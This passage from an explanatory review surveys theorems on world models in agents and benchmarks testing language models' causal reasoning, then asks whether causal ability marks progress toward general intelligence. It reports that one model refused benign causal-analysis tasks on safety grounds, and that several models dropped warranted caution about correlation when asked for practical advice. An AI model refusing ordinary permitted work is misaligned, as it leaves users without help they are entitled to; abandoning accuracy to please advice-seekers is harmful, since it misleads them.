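Short-sighted agents do not need such a model. If every goal concerns only the next state, the robot just needs to know which action is most likely to reach it. It might know that pushing the door works better than pulling it, which would be true whether the probabilities of success were 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

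They also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's standard. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which tend to fail on some goals, though the environment was tiny.

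### Causal relations the transition probabilities leave open

Transition probabilities contain some causal information because they describe what happens when the agent acts, but they may not show how variables influence each other within a single time step. Suppose that after each action, either a coin toss decides X and Y copies it with occasional errors, or a coin toss decides Y and X copies it in the same way. The transition probabilities are identical in both cases, so a robot can plan equally well for any goal without knowing which is true. It could tell the two cases apart only by intervening on X or Y alone.

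Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment. An agent could therefore pursue a very wide range of goals in one environment without knowing the direction of some causal links.

Counterfactual questions also remain unanswered, as they did after a perfect trial in the hospital example. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even exact transition probabilities do not answer them unless the outcome of each action is certain.

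### Randomness and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets always achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Below the limit, the observer can estimate the probabilities by checking which bet the agent makes more often, although the error bound is larger. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for agents that do not randomise.

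Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. A robot could choose between the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. If P = 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.34 and of four is 0.24, so the robot should prefer three failures to one opening, and one opening to four failures. These two choices show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

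The extension to partly observed environments is harder to interpret, because the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, and so seems to require the agent to know about states it cannot tell apart. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states and that the agent has unlimited time. The agent only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. After making its first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying states. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

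Nayebi avoids this difficulty by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a series of actions. Suppose an event has probability 0.9. Betting against it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, a loss of 89% relative to the best bet. An agent whose average loss on such bets is at most 5% can therefore bet against it at most 5.6% of the time. If the event has probability 0.51, always betting against it means a loss of only about 4%, so the agent can stay within the 5% limit without knowing which outcome is more likely.

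The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. A robot may see identical corridors after turning left and after turning right, but have a 90% chance of finding a charger ahead after one turn and a 10% chance after the other. If its memory does not distinguish the two turns, it must bet the same way after both, and its relative loss averages 44%.

A bet for or against an event shows only whether its probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds until the agent switches. Unlike the earlier theorems, these results require only low average regret, so a few failures do not invalidate them.

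### Other selection theorems

Selection theorems are results that infer an agent's internal structure from its performance. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an early example, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. People often summarise it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, it actually proves that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that always takes the same action meets that description, even though it carries no information about the system.

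Leonard Savage's representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. The theorems of Richens and his co-authors recover the environment's true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. If the agent is only consistent with its own model, the method for many goals recovers that model, accurate or not.

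*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that "world model" can mean anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, so it helps to ask which facts an agent must know to succeed. Nayebi stresses that this depends on the tasks, because no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) applies this idea to single transitions. Because general agents do better on some tasks than on others, the paper uses goals that isolate one transition at a time and certifies only the transitions an agent handles reliably, so a robot might have a certified model of doors but not of stairs.

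## Testing language models and agents for causal reasoning

Theorems about ideal agents leave open what existing systems can do. The systems that matter most here are language models and the agents built on them, programs in which a language model works in steps, for example by running code or ordering experiments. A causal question may call on any of four abilities:

- Recalling a known fact. Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude?
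- Calculating from a given graph. Severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Given the probabilities in the hospital example, what share of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone? (0.70.)
- Inferring a graph from data. A and B are each correlated with C but are independent of each other, and no two of the three share a hidden cause. Does A influence C? (Under faithfulness it must, because only the collider A → C ← B fits.)
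- Choosing what evidence to gather. The graph is A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C, and you may set one variable. Which one? (B.)

A system can often answer a question meant to test one ability by using another. If a calculation question is about smoking and cancer, a model may guess the answer from its training text. Invented variable names prevent this, as do numbers that make the right answer surprising. If a story explains which variables influence which, a system can draw the causal graph without using the data. And if the question names the comparison to make, it doesn't test whether the system would choose it unprompted.

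### Early tests and the causal parrots argument

CLadder, released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, tests calculation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) describes it as about 10,000 problems covering Pearl's three levels. Each problem supplies the graph and the necessary probabilities. The leading models of the time made systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) points out that every CLadder question has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize insufficient evidence.

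The same group's Corr2Cause, also from 2023, tests whether language models can infer a causal graph from a description in words. Each item lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models did hardly better than guessing. Training on similar items helped, but the trained models failed when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

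Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* that language models can repeat causal claims without inferring them from data. Text is full of sentences such as "altitude affects temperature", so a model that learns which words go together also learns which causal claims people make. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) accepts that language models absorb causal knowledge from the wording of scientific text, but adds that this wording reflects real causes because the writers understood them. This is why a model can often tell from the names of two variables which one causes the other.

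### Learning to experiment from records

The argument may seem to imply that a system trained only on records can never learn to investigate anything. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can, with a design that has three parts:

1. An expert program faces a set of variables joined by an unknown causal graph. It first experiments by changing variables and watching the others. It then receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and uses what it found.
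2. A neural network learns to imitate the expert's choices from records of many such episodes. It takes no actions of its own during training.
3. In the test, the network acts for itself in new systems, some of which contain causal links that were absent from all the training records.

The network experimented, found the new causal links and used them to reach its goals. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model could learn such a strategy from a few worked examples with explanations.

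This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The network received the records passively, but they described interventions that the expert had made, and the network obtained new interventional data during the test. It had learned a procedure for finding causal graphs, including ones it hadn't been trained on. Language models could in principle learn such a procedure from written accounts of experiments. The result doesn't show that they have, since the network's training records came from an expert that always investigated well.

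### Analysing data and declining to answer

Leban and colleagues built CausalDS to test agents that analyse data. They generated 953 artificial studies, each based on a hidden structural causal model. A language model named the variables and wrote a story about them. A program then generated the data, often replacing important variables with noisy measurements. The agent receives the story and the data and can run code, but has no internet access.

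In one study, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody recorded it, so the correct answer to a question about the average effect of irrigation is that the data cannot determine it. The subsidy is like the offer of a drug in the earlier trial, which showed the drug's effect only on patients who accepted the offer. The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was claiming that an effect could be determined when it could not, usually by relying on a variable like the subsidy.

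Twelve models each took two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, with a mix based partly on published causal studies, and the hard exam has 200. The table shows results for three of the newest models on questions with exact answers, such as yes or no. The columns on declining cover questions the model should have declined to answer and any others it wrongly declined.

| Model | Realistic: right when answering | Realistic: right about declining | Hard: right when answering | Hard: right about declining |
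|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 82% | 52% | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the most consistent. It passed 94% of the exact-answer questions on the realistic exam in all three runs, and 87% on the hard exam. Only 16 of the realistic questions required the model to decline, so each one changes the score on those questions by about six percentage points.

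All the models were worse at judging the precision of their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the failures the intervals were centred on the truth but too narrow. This is the main reason GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Every model recovered the causal graph almost perfectly, but did so from the story rather than the data. CausalDS therefore tests calculation and estimation, and provides little evidence about causal discovery. Its marking also depends on assumptions. An economist who assumes that irrigation has the same effect on every farm could use the subsidy to estimate that effect, but would lose marks.

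The wording of some stories triggered safety refusals from Claude Fable 5.1, which lowered its score on the realistic exam. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed 67 of 686 candidate studies because that model refused them.

### Choosing experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can decide what to investigate. In one part, ACED-Repair, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments. Each experiment either records 400 units as they are or sets chosen controls on a fresh batch of 400. The agent must then recommend a fix and explain what caused the drop.

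The names and units are realistic, but a program assigns each control's causal role at random, so recalled facts don't help. Some controls act on the real cause, while others only relieve symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The data also contain traps, such as a confounder that makes a harmful change look helpful.

Chen and colleagues score a fix by simulating it and calculating

benefit = (output with the fix − output with no change) / (output with the best fix − output with no change).

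The agent's recommended fix passes if it scores at least 0.9, meaning it achieves at least 90% of the improvement the best fix would. For example, if output has fallen to 70 and the best fix would restore it to 100, the agent's fix must bring it to at least 97. The agent's causal explanation must also score at least 0.8 on a separate check.

GPT-6 Astra passed both requirements in 43% of 54 test systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. The next table shows how far each model got in its first run, as a percentage of the systems:

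| Model | Tested a control on the real cause by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The two GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the relevant controls or tested them in the wrong direction.

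None of the models tested could reliably repair a system whose fault had two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about one attempt in 18, and did no better on tasks where a treatment helped one group of units and harmed another.

A simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with output and then tests them fixed about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is not quite even, because the script did not have to write its requests in ordinary language and kept all its data in memory. The script was also poor at explaining the cause, but finding a working fix in this test requires little causal reasoning beyond trying the most likely controls.

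The scores also depend on the rules of the test. At each turn the agent sees only its last result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues provided the full history instead, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, so part of the difficulty was keeping good notes. Scores also vary widely between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three runs. The test assigns causal roles at random, so it doesn't measure the background knowledge that would help a real engineer.

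In the other part, ACED-Query, the question already names the comparison or decision, and the agent has four turns to request data and answer. On simple questions, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% with some version of the agent program. On harder ones, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with a program that separates planning, coding and interpretation. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% with that program, but 77% with one that handles everything in a single prompt. GPT-6 Astra scored far below Claude Opus 5.5 here but far above it in ACED-Repair, so neither part measures a general causal ability independent of the set-up.

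### Designing a study

Social scientists often cannot run an experiment and have to find a suitable comparison in existing records. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms. A model receives a study's background and aim, without a graph or data, and must propose a design, including the variables, comparison groups and method. To limit memorisation, the main test uses 74 papers published in 2025.

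The best unaided model was GPT-5.1, which scored 0.578 out of 1. It is older than the models in the CausalDS and ACED tables, so this result is weak evidence about the newest ones. Dividing the work among several copies of the model, including one that criticised the design and one that ran it on simulated data, raised the score to 0.665.

GPT-5.1 chose the published paper's method 49% of the time. Of the 74 papers, 42 use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. A program that always chose this method would have been right 57% of the time.

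When marking, Shi and colleagues treat the published design as the correct one, so a different but equally valid design can lose points. They also do not measure whether a proposed design would produce an accurate estimate.

### Counterfactual questions

Language models have scored well on CRASS, a multiple-choice test in which each question states one event and asks what would have happened without it. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, warn that results on such short questions are weak evidence of how models handle cases with many interacting events, and that a model may find the answer through superficial clues in the options.

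Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers grade the explanation. GPT-5.4 divides each response into claims and checks whether the text supports each causal link between them. It also marks the response against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%.

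The check on causal links covers only what the response expresses, so a clearly argued but false claim can pass. The same developer made the grader and the winning model, GPT-5.5, which could favour GPT-5.5 if models give higher scores to writing that resembles their own.

Formal counterfactual questions don't need such a grader. The CausalDS exams include some, such as how much a treatment changed the outcome for those who received it. On the realistic exam, these were the easiest tasks once Leban and colleagues allowed for noisy measurements, mostly because many required only deciding whether the data could determine the answer. So being at the top of Pearl's hierarchy does not by itself make a question hard for a language model.

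### Training on causal simulators

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, used structural causal models written as computer code to produce both questions and answers. A question gives all the equations and asks what would follow from an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model tries to answer questions about a small system.
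2. A program runs the code and keeps only the correct solutions.
3. The model trains on those solutions and moves on to a larger system.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on systems whose variables had meaningless four-letter names, and tested it on new systems of that kind and on systems with medical names:

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
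| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points on problems with meaningless names and 13 on those with medical names, so about half of the gain transferred. It also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language, and on separate problems based on school mathematics and small published networks. Unlike the models trained on Corr2Cause, this one kept part of its gain when the names and wording changed. Training on code first and then on text gave the best results on text problems. A larger model also improved when trained on simulators it had written itself.

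All this work involves calculating from known equations, most of them without randomness. An agent that can run the code could get the result of an intervention directly, so the scores matter less for agents with tools. When several counterfactual outcomes fit the facts, Astorga and colleagues accept any of them. For the patient whose chance of rescue lay anywhere between one sixth and five sixths, this rule would reward a confident yes and a confident no equally. Such training does not encourage a model to report that the evidence leaves the question open.

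### Giving an agent a causal model

Another option is to supply the causal knowledge from outside. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) studied agents that coordinate several services, such as payment and shipping in a shop. If a hidden factor influenced both past actions and their results, predictions learned from past sequences will be wrong when the agent chooses the action itself. In a simulation, strengthening the hidden factor's influence raised the squared error of these predictions from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a correct causal model stayed at 0.04. The causal model's advantage shrank when the recorded variables revealed more about the hidden factor.

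CausalCompose looks for actions in one service that repeatedly precede changes in another, and records these links in a graph. Before the agent acts, the method checks that the necessary earlier steps have happened and predicts the consequences. If N trials test each of E true links, and each trial reveals the link with probability at least p, the chance of missing any link is at most E·exp(−Np). With 10 links, 20 trials and p = 0.3, the bound is 2.5%. It does not cover false links, and the rule keeps a link after a single apparent response.

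The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in three standard test environments:

| Help given to the agent | Household tasks | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Predictions from past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true graph alone made almost no difference to household tasks but helped a lot in retail, where the order of steps determines which actions are valid. In a separate retail and airline test, highlighting the current goal without changing the true graph raised success from 45% to 75%. An explicit causal model seems to help when the task depends on known prerequisites and the agent sees the relevant link when it must act. The size of the benefit is uncertain. With only 134 household tasks, chance could plausibly produce an eight-point gap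 in a single run, and Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons.

### The effect of wording on caution

A model may recognise that a correlation does not establish a cause and still not say so. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation too weak to support a causal claim. Okumura gave four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the same figures in an academic question and in a request for practical advice. Each model withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of its academic answers, but in 7% to 18% of its practical ones. When the practical request was for a recommendation or a justification, the models withheld a causal judgement in one response in 200.

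When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently produce the right objections. But the reminder also hinted at the desired answer, and caution was correct in all six scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have objected just as readily to a sound causal claim. Zhao and colleagues describe errors in both directions. GPT models tended to infer causes where there were none, while Qwen models sometimes did not infer a cause that the text clearly supported.

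### How reliably current models show each ability

Language models are good at recalling well-documented facts, though memorised test answers make their accuracy hard to measure. The best models are now also good at calculating answers from a stated graph. GPT-6 Astra is right on about nine in ten exact questions, including those it should decline to answer. On the realistic exam, other recent models get about half of the unanswerable questions wrong, and a model that is cautious elsewhere can lose that caution when asked for advice.

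There is least evidence on whether models can infer a causal graph from data. CausalDS reveals the graph in the story, and the Corr2Cause results are from 2023. ACED-Query includes ten tasks that ask for all the causes or all the effects of a variable, and these get harder as the graph grows. In ACED-Repair, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause. An agent that can run code could also use a program such as PC or FLOP to infer the graph, but its answer would then depend on that program's assumptions.

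Choosing evidence is the least reliable of the four. The best agents almost always test a relevant control, but they complete and explain fewer than half of the repairs, and almost none when the problem has two causes.

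## Whether causal ability marks progress toward general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers look for a marker, a narrower ability whose growth shows how close machines are getting. A good marker meets four conditions:

- General intelligence requires it.
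- Weaker systems lack it.
- Testers can measure it separately from memory.
- Gains in it predict gains in other abilities.

Progress in chess did not predict progress on other tasks. Chess once looked like a good marker of progress toward general intelligence because it was easy to score and early programs played it badly, but the programs that eventually beat every human player could only play chess.

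### The case for a causal marker

Pearl argued in 2018 that people owe their dominance to a mental model of the world that they can alter in imagination. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles their eyesight, while people developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years. He compared machine learning to evolution because machine learning slowly adjusts parameters to a stream of data. He wrote that giving a program a different goal would not help as long as the goal concerned only the observed data.

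A causal model is also compact. If each of 20 binary variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A graph with at most 160 probabilities can predict the results of all of them, provided there are no hidden common causes and no variable has more than three direct causes. In The Peterman Post's interview *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl says that faking intelligence amounts to having it, because a machine that stored every answer would need an impossibly large memory. He adds that language models avoid this problem by using answers that people have already worked out.

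Elias Bareinboim, who directs the Causal AI Lab at Columbia University, wants to build agents that reason from explicit causal models and can identify which questions their data can answer. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Bareinboim, 2025) tested whether language models have the more basic knowledge of how often things occur. The benchmark covers distributions, such as the sex of computer science graduates in the United States, rather than the single facts used in older tests, such as the capital of England. The models got the distributions wrong, and Bareinboim concludes that their knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals must be limited too.

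Someone who knew the results of every possible intervention would also know the observational distribution, because leaving everything alone counts as an intervention. Knowing only particular effects isn't enough to work out that distribution. A trial report from the hospital might give a model the recovery rates with treatment (70%) and without it (60%), but not how many patients the doctors usually treat.

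In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman drew on psychology to argue that people learn quickly because they build causal models out of parts they already have, including an early understanding of physical objects and of other people's aims. One of their examples is the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network that had played for 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester with about two hours of practice. People can also switch straight away to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score.

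The argument about speed has weakened since then. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which matched or beat the human benchmark on about half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It learned its own model of how a game responds to moves, so its success supports the claim that models help, but not the claim that designers must build in the parts. High scores on a game's usual goal also don't show that a system can switch goals.

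The psychologist Alison Gopnik studies how children find causes. Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* reports her central idea that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and revising their beliefs. Her best-known test uses a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets, and memory is little help because no child has seen the box before. At first the researchers placed the objects on the box themselves, but Gopnik told Sandusky that the children always wanted to try it.

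In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) describes the gap between children and AI through three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay creature that comes to life and escapes control. She told the Templeton Foundation that this is the wrong story for current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Gopnik sees language models in a similar way, as a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have found out, as writing and print do.

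When Sandusky asked Gopnik how likely AGI was within ten years, though, she answered zero, because she doesn't think there is any such thing. Her work supports the claim that children learn causal relationships and machines do so badly, but it doesn't support using causal learning as a measure of progress toward AGI.

### How well the case meets the first two conditions

General intelligence surely requires some causal ability, since even planning a meal requires predicting the results of actions. It's harder to say how much causal ability it requires. Richens and Everitt's theorem that agents must have a causal model applies only to agents that cope with every shift in a very broad class, which people don't. The computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar pointed out to Sandusky that people often see causes in coincidences and then look for evidence to confirm them.

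Some weaker systems also have causal ability. The PC algorithm infers causal graphs but can do nothing else. Ross King's laboratory robot was choosing its own experiments in 2004, and in the ACED-Repair test a short script found working fixes almost as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sandusky notes that even cats and crows seem to have some working knowledge of cause and effect.

None of these has the ability to investigate almost any unfamiliar system. A causal marker of progress toward general intelligence would have to test that ability on subjects including machines, patients, markets and people. But a broader test also depends more on reading, planning, arithmetic and keeping notes, which brings it closer to a test of general intelligence as a whole.

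### Whether the limit on observational data still applies

Pearl's original argument relied on the limits of observational data. Those limits hold for any learner, human or machine, that has only such data. A language model also has reports of interventions, although it only reads about them. For example, its training text may include the sentence "in a randomised trial, 70% recovered with the drug and 60% without it".

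Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a signal and either shot would kill. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After several prompts, ChatGPT correctly said no, because the second soldier would still have fired. Pearl conceded that text can contain answers from the higher levels of his causal hierarchy, but said that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

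Newer models have partly overcome that second limitation. In the CauSim experiments, GPT-5.5 correctly answered nearly half the questions about systems with meaningless variable names, which it could not have looked up, though it still did better with familiar words.

Butkus (2025) objects to the principle behind the original argument, because data that a learner receives passively can include the results of interventions. The paper supports this objection with a small language model trained to predict the next symbol in descriptions of simulated linear systems. For some systems, the training data contained only the results of interventions, but the model could still answer counterfactual questions about them using a method it had learned from other systems. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the results of interventions determine those answers when the equations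 are linear. But the model still had to work out the equations and apply them, which Pearl had said such training could not achieve.

The philosophers Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that language models disprove Pearl's criticism of AI, but that structural causal models are still valuable. They see a use for agents with a separate program for causal inference.

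Records of other people's actions are less reliable than reports of trials. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a learner can pick up causality from records of what someone knew, what they decided, what they did and what happened. What the person knew matters most. If the hospital's notes include the severity that doctors acted on, a learner can adjust for it and find that treatment helps. If the notes leave severity out, treatment looks harmful, and more notes like these will not correct the mistake.

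A system that acts gets interventional data directly. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, reaches "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but he said it could infer nothing about an untried third move or the effect of doing two things together.

Pearl's claim about untried moves is too strong. Chess programs constantly choose moves in positions that are new to them, because they generalise from similar positions and use the rules to look ahead. His claim about combinations is better supported. The networks that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested predicted the effects of new gene pairs no better than adding the two genes' separate effects did.

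Pearl has kept his conclusion but changed his argument for it. In January 2026, in a conversation with Harris titled *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he was still arguing that language models will not lead to AGI. In The Peterman Post interview, he says these models summarise interpretations that doctors and other writers have already made, and would have difficulty with raw data. Researchers can test this claim about what the models can do, but no theorem settles it once a system can run its own experiments.

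### What success in mathematics and programming shows

The main argument against using causal ability to mark progress toward general intelligence is that AI systems have made major advances without being given causal graphs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. AI systems also write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

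Skill in mathematics has little bearing on causal learning. A theorem can be proved from axioms and definitions alone, a program can check the proof, and no hidden common cause can make a valid proof fail. But in the hospital example, even a perfect mathematician with only the table of treatments and recoveries could not tell whether the treatment works, because the table fits causal graphs that give opposite answers. Mathematical skill does help with calculating an effect once the graph is known, but the best models already do this well.

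The proofs are evidence against the broader claim that systems trained on text can only repeat what people have written, because nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP before. A causal test would also have been a poor guide to this advance, one of the largest in recent AI, unless the models' causal ability was growing at the same time.

Programming is closer to causal learning. To find a bug, an agent changes one line, runs the program again and checks whether the error is gone. This is an unusually good intervention because it changes exactly what the agent intended and takes almost no time or effort. The agent can even answer some counterfactual questions by experiment. It can restore the program to its earlier state, with the same inputs and random numbers, and find out what would have happened with a different line, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a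 different treatment.

Coding agents get plenty of practice in finding causes, but in conditions that remove most of the difficulties. Their experiments are easy to run and exact, and they can usually inspect every variable. Success in these conditions is weak evidence that they could work out the causes of a disease from a few expensive trials and incomplete records.

### Whether poor research judgement is a causal weakness

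Research is a harder case because people must decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

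The research group Epoch AI examined this kind of judgement in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

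Only some of these weaknesses look causal. A model that settles for its first attempt may never run the second experiment that would rule out another explanation, which is a failure to choose evidence. But settling also happens outside causal work, as when someone keeps the first draft of an essay. Picking out the key findings requires a sense of what readers care about, and preferring one's own work is a failure of self-assessment. Reusing old ideas fits Gopnik's description of a technology that passes on existing knowledge, although an idea can be new without being about causes.

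Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same task twice, once as it stands and once with the correct graph and the results of every useful experiment. If the second report were as poor as the first, the weakness would lie in something other than causal ability. Results from causal tests suggest that much of it might. GPT-6 Astra did clearly better on ACED-Repair when it could see the full history instead of relying on its own notes, although the causal problem was the same.

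### Whether a causal score adds anything

Causal scores might rise only because models are improving overall. Konrad Kording told Sandusky that AI systems lack people's inborn bias towards causal explanations, so they need enormous amounts of data before they are forced to discover how the world works. If he is right, general training can eventually produce causal ability, and a causal test might only measure what broader tests already measure.

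The question has the structure of a causal graph:

causal score ← general ability → research performance

Suppose that, across many models, general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with causal scores and 0.8 with research performance. If the graph is complete, causal scores and research performance have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and among equally able models the causal score predicts nothing. If the correlation is 0.80 instead, holding general ability fixed leaves a correlation of

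(0.80 − 0.72)/√((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.31.

The causal score would then be useful. But detecting a correlation of that size requires testing about 80 models, and CausalDS tested 12 and ACED-Query 17. Models from the same company also resemble each other, which makes the effective sample even smaller. So nobody yet knows whether causal ability meets the fourth condition.

General tests don't capture every difference between models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, yet on its real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on a causal test might help explain part of such a gap. Present evidence suggests the choice of test would matter, because GPT-6 Astra did much better than Claude Opus 5.5 at repairing systems but much worse at the harder questions about data. Since these two tests rank the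 same models in opposite orders, they can't both measure a single underlying ability.

### Two other markers

The organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person and fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. A simple version is

P(success) = 1/(1 + t/h),

where t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One obvious difficulty is that testers need ever longer tasks, along with people to time on them.

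A second marker is the share of research work that agents finish. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Writing that code does not obviously require more causal reasoning than monitoring does, so something else probably explains the gap.

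The share of delegated tasks that agents finish depends on which tasks people delegate. If agents finish 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half the delegated tasks are hard, the share is 50%. If researchers keep more of the hard tasks for themselves, so that only a fifth of the delegated tasks are hard, the share rises to 68% even though the agents haven't changed.

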